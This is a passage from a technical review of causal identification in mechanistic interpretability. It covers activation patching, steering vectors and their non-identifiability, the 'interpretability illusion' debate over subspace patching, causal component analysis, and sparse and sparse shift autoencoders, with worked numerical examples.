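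On the task with Mary and John, earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes use one circuit and GPT-2 models another. The scores are consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one with an equivalent mechanism. But the method starts from a circuit, so if several circuits fit, the variants depend on which one the researcher chose.

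The definition also depends on which alignments are allowed. If every alignment is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies, and implementations of different algorithms can no longer be distinguished. If the allowed alignments are restricted but still include swapping two neurons, "NAND on the left" and "NAND on the right" become one interpretation, because they are the same algorithm under two alignments. Treating them as one is reasonable for someone asking which algorithm a network uses, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know which neuron to patch, because the two versions predict opposite results.

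### Validation and identification

Each of the 45,543 interpretations in the main XOR network passed the test its inventors had set for it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers often confuse passing such a test with establishing a cause. Validation shows how well an explanation agrees with the measurements, but identification requires a reason why those measurements support this explanation and exclude its rivals. For activation patching, they list three assumptions that such a reason usually needs: the selected components include all the relevant causal pathways, patching does not activate normally inactive pathways, and the score reflects the property of interest.

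They examined ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing to find out how often papers state such assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Eight relied wholly or partly on a validation score where they needed an argument for identification. The other two, which distinguished validation scores from arguments for identification, were about the failures of such scores.

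Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person classified them, so the results are weak evidence about the field as a whole. They then had two people classify 30 papers independently. These coders also found no dedicated section, but they saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, so they could not have seen a section in the body. The larger audit therefore adds almost nothing to the finding about sections.

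The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, giving the same answer 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.26. Lin and Liu take this as further evidence that papers state their assumptions unclearly. It could equally mean that the categories were unclear, or that abstracts contain too little to judge by.

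Their recommendation depends less on these counts than on the distinction. They ask authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For a claim such as "overwriting this neuron with zero lowers the score by 27% on these prompts", an author needs to add little beyond the exact intervention and the prompts, because the experiment computes the effect directly. An author who claims that the XOR network computes NAND in its right neuron would also have to say which alignment maps were allowed, which other formulas and locations the search covered, and whether patching the neurons left out of the explanation also changes the output.

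## Steering and subspace patching: intervening along a direction in an activation

The interventions described so far replace one value with another. Many policies instead change the value each case already has. For example, a hospital might keep every patient in intensive care one day longer than planned. Sani, Lee and Shpitser (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects Defined by Shift Interventions*, call this a shift intervention. It sets a variable to a fixed function of its natural value, meaning the value it would have had without the intervention. Researchers do something similar when they steer a language model by adding a vector to one of its activations.

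### Adding to a natural value

With Y(a) again the outcome under treatment a, the average effect of adding d to everyone's treatment A is

E[Y(A + d) − Y].

The effect depends on the value of A each case starts from. Gilbert, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *A causal inference framework for spatial confounding*, give the example of an exposure that matters only above some threshold. Raising it slightly may have no effect on a population far below the threshold and a large effect on one close to it. If the outcome is linear in the treatment, the effect of adding one unit equals the regression coefficient, but the estimand also makes sense without linearity.

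Let C be the observed variables used for adjustment. The identifying formula is

E[Y(A + d)] = Σ P(a, c) E[Y | A = a + d, C = c],

where the sum runs over all recorded combinations of a and c. Each case receives the average outcome of the recorded cases that have the same c and a treatment higher by d. The formula requires two conditions:

- **Shift ignorability:** among cases with the same c, those with treatment a would have the same outcomes at a + d, on average, as those whose treatment is already a + d.
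- **Shift positivity:** whenever a occurs together with c, so does a + d.

The second condition can't hold exactly for a treatment with an upper limit, because applying it repeatedly implies that a + 2d, a + 3d and so on also occur. In *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies*, Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by adding d only where the result stays within the range for similar cases. They call such rules modified treatment policies, a name from earlier work. In another of their examples, everyone exercises for at least 30 minutes a day, and people who already do change nothing.

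Sani and colleagues used hospital records to estimate how an extra day in intensive care affects readmission. Here is an invented version. Half the patients have a mild illness and stay one, two or three days. The other half have a severe illness and stay four, five or six days. Within each half, the three lengths are equally common. The readmission rates are:

| | Shortest stay | Middle stay | Longest stay |
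|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (1, 2 or 3 days) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Severe (4, 5 or 6 days) | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

At present 23.5% of patients return. Suppose everyone stays a day longer, except those who already have the longest stay for their illness. The return rate for mild patients becomes (0.14 + 0.11 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.12, and for severe patients (0.31 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.27. The overall rate falls by 4 percentage points, to 19.5%.

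The same records can't determine what would happen if everyone stayed exactly four days, because no mild patient did. The readmission rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The interventions differ in what the records must contain for each value of c:

| Intervention | Treatment values that must occur with each c |
|---|---|
| Set A to one value a | a |
| Set A to each possible value in turn | All values of A |
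| Add d to every case | a + d, for every a that occurs with c |
| Add d only where a + d occurs with c | None beyond those already recorded |

Data can sometimes identify the effect of setting a fixed value but not the effect of a shift. For example, if some patients with each illness stayed three days but none stayed longer, the records could identify the effect of setting everyone's stay to three days, but not the effect of adding a day to every stay.

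When a policy acts repeatedly, the natural value at each step is the value the treatment would take if the policy stopped just before that step. Díaz and colleagues note that identification then requires records of the causes each treatment shares with later treatments, as well as those it shares with later outcomes. *Identifying the Causal Effects of Cross-World Policies* gives complete identification criteria for a wider class of policies, which may also depend on the natural values of earlier variables.

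### Steering a language model

To make a model write more formally, a researcher can write pairs of prompts that differ in formality and record the activations h at one layer. The steering vector v is the average difference between the formal and the informal activations. On a new prompt u, the researcher replaces h(u) with h(u) + αv, where α is the strength, and lets the network compute the rest. If m(u) is a score of the output, the average effect is

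E[m(u | do(h(u) + αv)) − m(u)].

This is the shift estimand, with h(u) as the treatment and αv as the amount added. Running the network twice per prompt gives both terms, so we need neither ignorability nor positivity.

Steering shifts the activation by the same amount for every prompt, so it preserves the differences between prompts, whereas setting the activation to a constant would erase them. If the researcher steers at every word while the model writes, later activations also reflect the words that earlier steering produced, as in a repeated treatment policy. As with patching, a large shift can push activations outside their normal range.

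### Vectors with the same effect

Knowing the exact effect of adding v does not show that v is the only vector with that effect. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the output is g(h₁) for some function g. Adding either α(1, 0) or α(1, 5) changes the output to g(h₁ + α), so we can't tell the two vectors apart from the output, even though their directions differ by about 79 degrees.

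A researcher could easily obtain the second vector. If the formal prompts were also longer than the informal ones, and h₂ recorded length, the average difference could be (1, 5). Adding this vector would make the model more formal, but calling it "the formality direction" would be a mistake because most of its magnitude comes from the difference in prompt length.

The researcher can still find out which activation the output responds to. The gradient of g with respect to the two activations has a second component of zero, so it points along h₁. This direction is unique, even though the vector to add is not. A second outcome could also distinguish the vectors, such as the length of the answer if h₂ affected it.

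Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this argument to real models. For small α, steering changes the logits by approximately αJv, where the matrix J contains the rate at which each logit changes with each activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0 form the null space of J. In the example with two activations, (0, 5) is in the null space.

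The algebra is correct, but it does not show that language models have such vectors. J differs from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to lie in its null space for every prompt. A language model also has more logits than activations in a layer, so J need not have a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore measured how much the activations from 200 prompts vary in each direction, and found almost no variation in most directions. But the output may respond strongly to a direction in which ordinary activations never vary. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are also the ones that have no effect on the output.

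### What the orthogonal perturbations show

Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v from 50 pairs of prompts and added a random vector at right angles to it. They then steered the models on 100 new prompts, with v alone and with the sum, and used classifiers to score the outputs for the trait.

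They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, Cohen's d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and stayed below 0.2 for every trait. With 50 random vectors, the average exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama, reaching 0.29.

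Similar trait scores can come from different outputs, so Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured how much the logits changed, using orthogonal vectors of the same length as v. Adding one of these vectors changed the logits 85% to 105% as much as adding v did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. A vector in the null space would have barely changed them.

They instead emphasise that adding an orthogonal vector to v changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But the replacement also removes the effect of v, so it should change the logits more. For formality in Llama, v changed the logits by 119 and the orthogonal vector by 64. If the effects of v and the random vector are at right angles and the random vector's effect is also 64, Pythagoras' theorem gives a distance of 135 for the replacement, close to the measured 137. The comparison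 is therefore no evidence that the orthogonal vectors are harmless.

The trait scores support the narrower claim that many vectors change the output without changing one trait much. This would be true even if the trait depended on a single direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so adding it barely moves the activation along that direction.

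Another test compared v with the direction in which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (their cosine was −0.54), but the difference between their effects was small (Cohen's d was 0.19). This figure doesn't compare either vector with an unsteered model, so it can't show whether both strongly affected sentiment, which would be striking, or neither had much effect.

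In a further test, on prompts like those used to compute v, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to classifier scores that vary more for these traits. But more variation would normally lower Cohen's d, which divides by the standard deviation. The experiments also cover only the middle layer of each model and don't test whether an extra constraint on v, such as sparsity, would make it unique.

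Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that steering a model successfully with v does not show that v represents a concept. The example with two activations is enough to establish this. How many interchangeable vectors a large model has is an open question.

### When steering works

Steering works much better for some concepts than for others. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) looked for properties of the activations that predict how well steering works. They tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability by how fast the margin between the desired and undesired answers grows with steering strength.

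The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two sets of activations. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 across all models, so it accounted for a little over half of the variation. Controlling for either the dataset or the layer lowered the correlation to 0.74.

Part of the correlation could be an artifact of v's length. If the researcher adds v at its full length, a longer v raises both the ratio and the effect of each unit of strength. But length can't explain all of the correlation, because a measure that ignores length predicts steerability almost as well. It measures how closely the individual pairs of prompts agree with the direction of v.

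Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that a high ratio means v is close to the concept's true direction. They created artificial activations by combining a known direction with others that acted as noise, and the ratio correlated strongly with how well v recovered the known direction (rank correlation 0.91). But these activations did not feed into a network, so the experiment doesn't show that better recovery makes steering more effective. Their results for real models are also correlational, as they point out, and cover only multiple-choice answers.

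A high ratio does not mean that v is unique either. If the formal and informal prompts differed consistently in h₂, the ratio could be high even though the output did not depend on h₂.

### Patching along one direction

A component that the output ignores makes no difference when someone adds a fixed vector. It can matter when someone patches along a direction, because it can determine how much to add. Let v have length one, and let s be the source prompt. Patching along v replaces h(u) with

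h(u) + (v · h(s) − v · h(u)) v.

Patching along a direction v is a distributed interchange intervention that copies only the activation's position along v. By 2023, researchers had begun to use such patches in alignment searches over subspaces to locate variables in language models. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can change the output as intended even if the network does not normally use that direction to carry the variable.

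"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" gives the example of a network with an input x and three activations, h = (x, 0, x). Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so the paper calls its direction disconnected. It calls the second direction dormant, because h₂ would affect the output but is always zero. Only h₃ appears to carry x to the output.

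Now patch from an input x′ along (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one. The position along this direction is x/√2 for the original input and x′/√2 for the source. The patch therefore adds (x′ − x)/2 to both h₁ and h₂, which gives

h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x).

The output is 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′, exactly what the network computes for the other input. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the possible patches give:

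| Copied from the source | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Position along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Copying both h₁ and h₂ doesn't change the output, but copying a single direction within them changes it completely. The difference in h₁ determines how far the patch moves the activation, and the patch changes the output by moving h₂. No input gives h₂ the value 2. Interchange intervention accuracy would be 100% for this direction, as it is for h₃.

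Variation in the activations is also a poor guide to the null space. In this network, all the variation is along (1, 0, 1), so a researcher who looked only at variation would wrongly class h₂ as irrelevant.

### The direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which position holds the repeated name, and that the name movers in later layers use this signal. A block of 3,072 neurons in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and its contribution had appeared negligible. A matrix converts the block's 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the block's output.

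They trained one direction in this block to make the model respond as if the names were in the other order. They trained another in the residual stream, the running total of all layers' outputs. To test for the illusion, they removed each direction's component in the relevant null space and patched along the remaining row-space component.

| Patched part | Share of the original margin removed | Answers flipped |
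|---|---|---|
| Whole block | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

As in the small network, patching one direction within the block produces a change that patching the whole block does not. Removing that direction's null-space part eliminates most of its effect. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a faithful representation of name order, so they don't reject patching along directions in general.

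They report the same phenomenon for facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Patching along one direction has approximately the same effect as a simple change in the weights. A dormant direction could therefore explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing layers that don't seem to store it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation may have a null-space part too. Some of the group developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used.

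They support this by applying the row-space test to h₃, the direction in the small network that everyone accepts as faithful. The row-space part of h₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would class h₃ as illusory.

The result depends on a detail. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45, and Wu and colleagues leave it at that length. They note that Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, and say that this would make the apparent illusion larger. Working through the patch gives the opposite result:

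| Direction tested | Full direction | Row-space part, own length | Row-space part, length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), or h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, patching along the row-space part of the faithful direction loses more of the effect than patching along the row-space part of the supposed illusion. After rescaling, neither patch loses any of the effect, because this network has a single output. Its row space therefore contains only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and patching along that direction always reproduces the source's output. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't define an illusion here, although their calculation doesn't apply to the rescaled version. In GPT-2, the block's row space can have up to 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish directions there.

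Their second objection is that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The direction in the block flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their replication gave a similar 4%, compared with 70% in the residual stream. They also point out that a large proportional fall in the margin can mean little. For example, the margin would halve if the probability of the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%.

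GPT-2 is usually much more confident than that. Makelov and colleagues give an average margin of 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that margin leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1. This clearly lowers the model's confidence, but it is far from the complete reversal in the small network, and an alignment search that required high accuracy would reject the direction.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and would probably fail on other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. This would exclude directions that work for only one pair, but not the direction (1, 1, 0) in the small network, which works for every pair of inputs.

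Whether (1, 1, 0) is an illusion there depends on how one divides the layer. If one divides it into the perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), they contribute x, −x and x to the output, so (1, 1, 0) does carry the input to the output, and (1, −1, 0) cancels it. Wu and colleagues see this as a second correct account of the same computation. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because one can rotate its hidden layer freely. They argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, and they find it implausible that so many blocks contain pairs of directions that cancel.

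Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along a direction can reproduce the right output even if copying every activation it touches would change nothing. The claim that the network doesn't use that direction in ordinary runs also assumes that the network's own division into components is the right one for describing its computation. No patching experiment can test that assumption, because both accounts of the small network predict the same output after every possible patch.

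## Sentiment and topic: recovering internal states before intervening on them

Rerunning GPT-2 does not show which of its activations represent gender or sentiment, and sentiment usually has no dedicated neuron. So the map from activations to concepts must also be identifiable. If several maps fit the data equally well, "setting sentiment" means a different intervention under each.

### Two accounts of the same activations

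Suppose each text has a sentiment s and a topic t, where t measures how technical the text is. Across texts, s and t are independent standard normal variables (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1). A layer has two activations, h₁ = s and h₂ = t. A researcher who sees only the activations could instead propose the hidden variables

u = (s + t)/√2 and v = (t − s)/√2,

which are s and t rotated by 45 degrees. These are also independent standard normal variables. The joint density of s and t depends only on s² + t², and a rotation leaves that sum unchanged.

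| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables | s and t | u and v |
| Activations | h₁ = s, h₂ = t | h₁ = (u − v)/√2, h₂ = (u + v)/√2 |
| Raising the first variable by 1 adds | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |

Both accounts predict the same activations, so recording more texts cannot distinguish them. But a researcher who believes the second account and raises "sentiment" will also make the text more technical.

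Gaussian variables are a special case if the map is linear. If s and t had uniform distributions instead, the recorded activations would fill a square, and its edges would reveal the right axes. This method fails if the map can be non-linear, because we can stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching. This gives two new independent variables with the same distributions as s and t, but each is a mixture of both. The position paper on causal claims by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cites Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) for the general result that no unsupervised method can recover hidden variables without further structure.

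Causal representation learning studies what further structure is enough for data to determine the inverse of an unknown function that turns hidden causal variables into observations. The usual aim is identifiability up to order and scale, which means that a method may return the variables in any order and may stretch each one, but may not mix them.

### A theorem about interventions on hidden variables

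Suppose someone collects a second set of texts from writers who try to be more positive, which raises the mean of s from 0 to 1 and leaves t unchanged. In the account that uses u and v, the mean of u rises to 0.71 and the mean of v falls to −0.71. A researcher who knows that only one hidden variable changed can therefore reject that account.

Liang, Kekić and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Component Analysis*, prove a general version of this for d hidden variables, which may influence one another. They assume that

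1. the observations are x = f(z), where f is invertible, f and its inverse are differentiable, and x has as many coordinates as there are hidden variables;
2. the researcher knows the causal graph of the hidden variables, though not the functions or distributions;
3. one dataset comes from the undisturbed system, and for each hidden variable there is another in which an intervention changed how that variable arises and nothing else, with the researcher knowing which variable it was;
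4. all the densities are differentiable and positive everywhere; and
5. the slope of the variable's log density, given its causes, differs before and after the intervention at almost every point.

Each recovered variable then depends only on the corresponding true variable and that variable's ancestors. If every intervention also cuts its target off from its causes, each recovered variable is an invertible function of the corresponding true variable alone. This is identifiability up to scale, where the rescaling may be nonlinear. The order of the variables is also known, because the researcher knows which variable each intervention targets.

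Two variables are enough to show how the proof works. Let topic (z₁) influence sentiment (z₂), and suppose that two models fit all three datasets. Let φ be the function that converts the first model's hidden variables into the second's. For each dataset, the densities p and q in the two models satisfy

ln p(z) = ln q(φ(z)) + ln |det Dφ(z)|,

where the last term accounts for the way φ stretches space. Now subtract the equation for the undisturbed data from the equation for the intervention on topic. Everything the intervention left alone cancels, including the stretching term:

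ln p̃₁(z₁) − ln p₁(z₁) = ln q̃₁(φ₁(z)) − ln q₁(φ₁(z)).

The tildes mark densities after the intervention. The left side does not contain z₂, so the derivative of the right side with respect to z₂ must be zero. That derivative is ∂φ₁/∂z₂ times the difference between the two slopes in assumption 5. The difference is almost never zero, so ∂φ₁/∂z₂ must be zero. The second model's topic is therefore a function of the first model's topic alone.

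For sentiment, the same subtraction leaves z₁ on the left side because topic influences sentiment, so φ₂ could still depend on both variables. An intervention that removes topic's influence on sentiment rules this out. Sentiment then has the same distribution p̃₂ for every topic, and φ₂ must always map it to the same distribution q̃₂. Only two invertible functions on a line can do this, one increasing and one decreasing, and φ₂ cannot switch between them as topic changes smoothly. So φ₂ depends only on sentiment.

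Assumption 5 excludes interventions that leave part of the distribution flat. Liang and colleagues construct a case with two independent variables in which all the densities are constant on the same square. One can take a circle inside this square and rotate the points in it around the centre, by an angle that shrinks to zero at the circle's edge, without changing any of the distributions. The rotated variables therefore fit every dataset, even though each combines the two true variables.

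The number of interventions is also close to the minimum. With d − 1 interventions, identification fails if the variable without an intervention has a cause among the others, though d − 1 are enough when all the hidden variables are independent.

Other work assumes the researcher knows less. Liang and colleagues show that, for independent variables, knowing that each dataset changes a different variable, without knowing which, is enough to identify the variables up to order and scale. If the intervention targets are completely unknown, they prove severe limits on what can be recovered. They also review work from the same period that does not assume the graph is known. One result assumes linear Gaussian relations among the hidden variables, and another uses pairs of interventions with further conditions on the distributions.

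All these results require interventions on the hidden variables. For a language model, that would mean collecting texts in which only one concept's distribution changes, and doing so for every concept the activations represent.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) requires neither a known graph nor known targets. It uses pairs of texts that differ in several concepts but not all, and nobody has to label which concepts changed. One pair, for example, describes two round frames that differ in attractiveness, colour and texture, but not in shape or type of object.

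In return, they assume that the model represents concepts linearly, so that the activations are z = Ac for a vector of concepts c and a fixed matrix A. The difference between the activations of two paired texts is then

δᶻ = Aδᶜ,

where δᶜ contains the changes in the concepts. Concepts that never change within a pair drop out of the equation. This helps because a model may represent far more concepts than it has activations in a layer, and only the varying ones have to fit.

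A sparse shift autoencoder learns a linear encoder that turns each difference into a short list of numbers and a linear decoder that reconstructs the difference from the list. It minimises the reconstruction error under a limit on the average count of non-zero numbers. Besides linearity, the guarantee requires that

- no varying concept's direction in activation space is a combination of the others;
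- the changes, taken together, span all the varying concepts;
- for each varying concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes to every other varying concept; and
- the sizes of the changes vary continuously, without fixed ratios between them.

If the limit equals the true average number of changed concepts, the decoder's columns are the concept directions up to order and scale. Adding a column to an activation then changes exactly one concept.

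Perfect reconstruction alone narrows the answer only to some invertible mixture of the true directions. Sparsity excludes the mixtures, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a third of pairs change only sentiment, a third only topic, and a third both. Let the true directions be (1, 0) for sentiment and (0, 1) for topic. The table gives the number of non-zero entries that each choice of directions needs:

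| Pair changes | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Topic only | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.33 | 2 | 1.67 |

All three choices reconstruct every difference perfectly, but only the true directions stay within a limit of 1.33.

With two concepts, the third condition requires some pairs that change only sentiment and some that change only topic. With three or more concepts, no pair has to change only one. For example, the condition holds for three concepts if each pair changes two of them and every combination of two occurs.

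### When sentiment and topic always change together

Without the first two rows of the table, every choice of directions needs two non-zero entries, so the sparsity limit rules out none of them and the rotation problem returns. If the two concepts also change in a fixed proportion, the method gives a wrong answer instead of leaving the directions undetermined. For example, when a rise of 1 in sentiment always comes with a rise of 1 in topic, every difference lies along (1, 1), and the sparsest code uses that single direction. A researcher who labels it "sentiment" and steers with it will change the topic just as much.

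In an intermediate case, some pairs change only sentiment, but topic never changes alone. The sentiment-only pairs force one direction to be (1, 0), so the researcher can steer sentiment correctly. The other direction could be (c, 1) for any number c, because pairs that change both concepts need two nonzero entries whatever c is. Steering "topic" may therefore change sentiment too. The encoder, by contrast, measures changes in topic correctly, but its measure of changes in sentiment is off by c times the change in topic.

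The condition on sizes also matters. Suppose two concepts are yes-or-no properties, so that every change is +1 or −1, and 80% of pairs change both. Describing a change along the true directions takes 1.8 nonzero entries on average. Using the directions (1, 1) and (−1, 1) takes only 1.2, because any change in both concepts lies along one of them, so these wrong directions are well within the limit. Grammatical gender and the language of a text, which both appear in the experiments, are close to yes-or-no properties.

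### The experiments

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They scored the results by the mean correlation between concept labels and learned dimensions, which is 1 if the two match up to order and scale. The scores for Gemma, compared with a large published sparse autoencoder (GemmaScope) and a linear classifier trained on the labels, were:

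| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, gender changes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts, up to two change per pair | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
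| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The fourth row is the best evidence for the method. The two concepts are correlated across texts, which makes it hard for the ordinary autoencoder to separate them, but each pair changes only one concept, so the pairs contain the information needed to tell them apart. The first two rows are a weak test because only one concept varies, so the differences should lie along one line whether or not the code is sparse.

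On the four datasets of real text, the classifier scored higher than the sparse shift autoencoder, so someone who has labels should probably use them. The sparse shift autoencoder beat GemmaScope on refusal by 0.01, which is less than the reported spread of 0.04 in its scores.

A steering vector for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, where vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. In generated biographies, the new method's gender vector produced female pronouns at a lower steering strength than GemmaScope's did.

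The link between identifiability and steering is less firm than these results suggest. The theorem assumes the autoencoder has exactly one dimension per varying concept. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text, so the experiments used as many dimensions as the layer has activations. When Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues increased the number of dimensions beyond the number of concepts, the identifiability score fell substantially but steering accuracy rose. They also replaced the count of non-zero entries with the sum of absolute values, which is easier to optimise but is not the quantity in the theorem.

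### Ordinary sparse autoencoders

A standard sparse autoencoder works on single activations rather than on differences between activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features or latents, and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Classical theory guarantees that the right dictionary can be recovered under certain conditions, mainly that its directions are nearly perpendicular. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues doubt that the directions for related concepts, such as truthfulness and harmlessness, meet this condition. Sparse autoencoders therefore have no general guarantee of recovering the right dictionary.

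Sparsity can favour the wrong features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, describes a blue square with two active features. A dictionary of nine can be sparser by giving each combination its own feature, so that a blue square activates only one, but it then has no feature for "blue".

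They compared dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 (43%) had no counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in a dictionary of 768. The more familiar figure of about a third seems to come from an earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann, Leask and colleagues, 2024), which gives the share as 35% but also reports the count of 657. Lin and Liu repeat this share as "approximately one-third". Adding the 657 features to the smaller dictionary cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they contain information that the smaller dictionary lacked.

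This shows that the smaller dictionary is incomplete, not that its features are arbitrary. Leask and colleagues also found that, between dictionaries of the same size, 94% of features had a close counterpart. This would not happen if each training run produced a different rotation, so it contradicts Lin and Liu's suggestion that, without a canonical set of features, the decomposition is arbitrary up to rotation.

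Their evidence that features are not basic units is more direct. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, and it broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. When they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

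Other dictionaries are much less reproducible. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders that penalise the total size of the features' activations were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features active. This may partly explain the 94% for GPT-2, since those dictionaries used a penalty, but the dictionary sizes and models also differ.

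An unstable feature may still lie in a subspace that different training runs recover. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while the unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. In artificial data, different runs recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into features differently. Similarly, in the Gaussian example, the data determine the plane containing sentiment and topic but not the axes within it. A researcher could therefore expect patching the whole subspace, unlike patching one unstable feature, to be nearly the same intervention after the autoencoder is retrained.

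### Checking the assumptions in a deployed model

Lin and Liu list four assumptions behind causal claims about sparse autoencoder features: that the dictionary is the model's own, that its features are indivisible, that each feature stands for one concept, and that no features are missing. Researchers have tested at least two of these directly, by breaking features into parts and by adding features from a larger dictionary. If retraining with another seed gives a different dictionary, that is evidence against the first assumption, that the model has a unique dictionary. Agreement between runs doesn't confirm it, because the runs may share a bias, such as one toward "blue square" over "blue".

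Sparse shift autoencoders are easier to check in one respect, because their main condition concerns the pairs of texts, which researchers can write themselves. If sentiment and topic always change together in the existing data, researchers can add reviews of the same film with opposite verdicts. They can also hold back some pairs that differ in one concept and test whether the recovered direction predicts the difference. Epidemiologists studying tar have no comparable option. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues add that with a guarantee, researchers know in advance what supports a claim, whatever the size of the model, so they may need fewer experiments.

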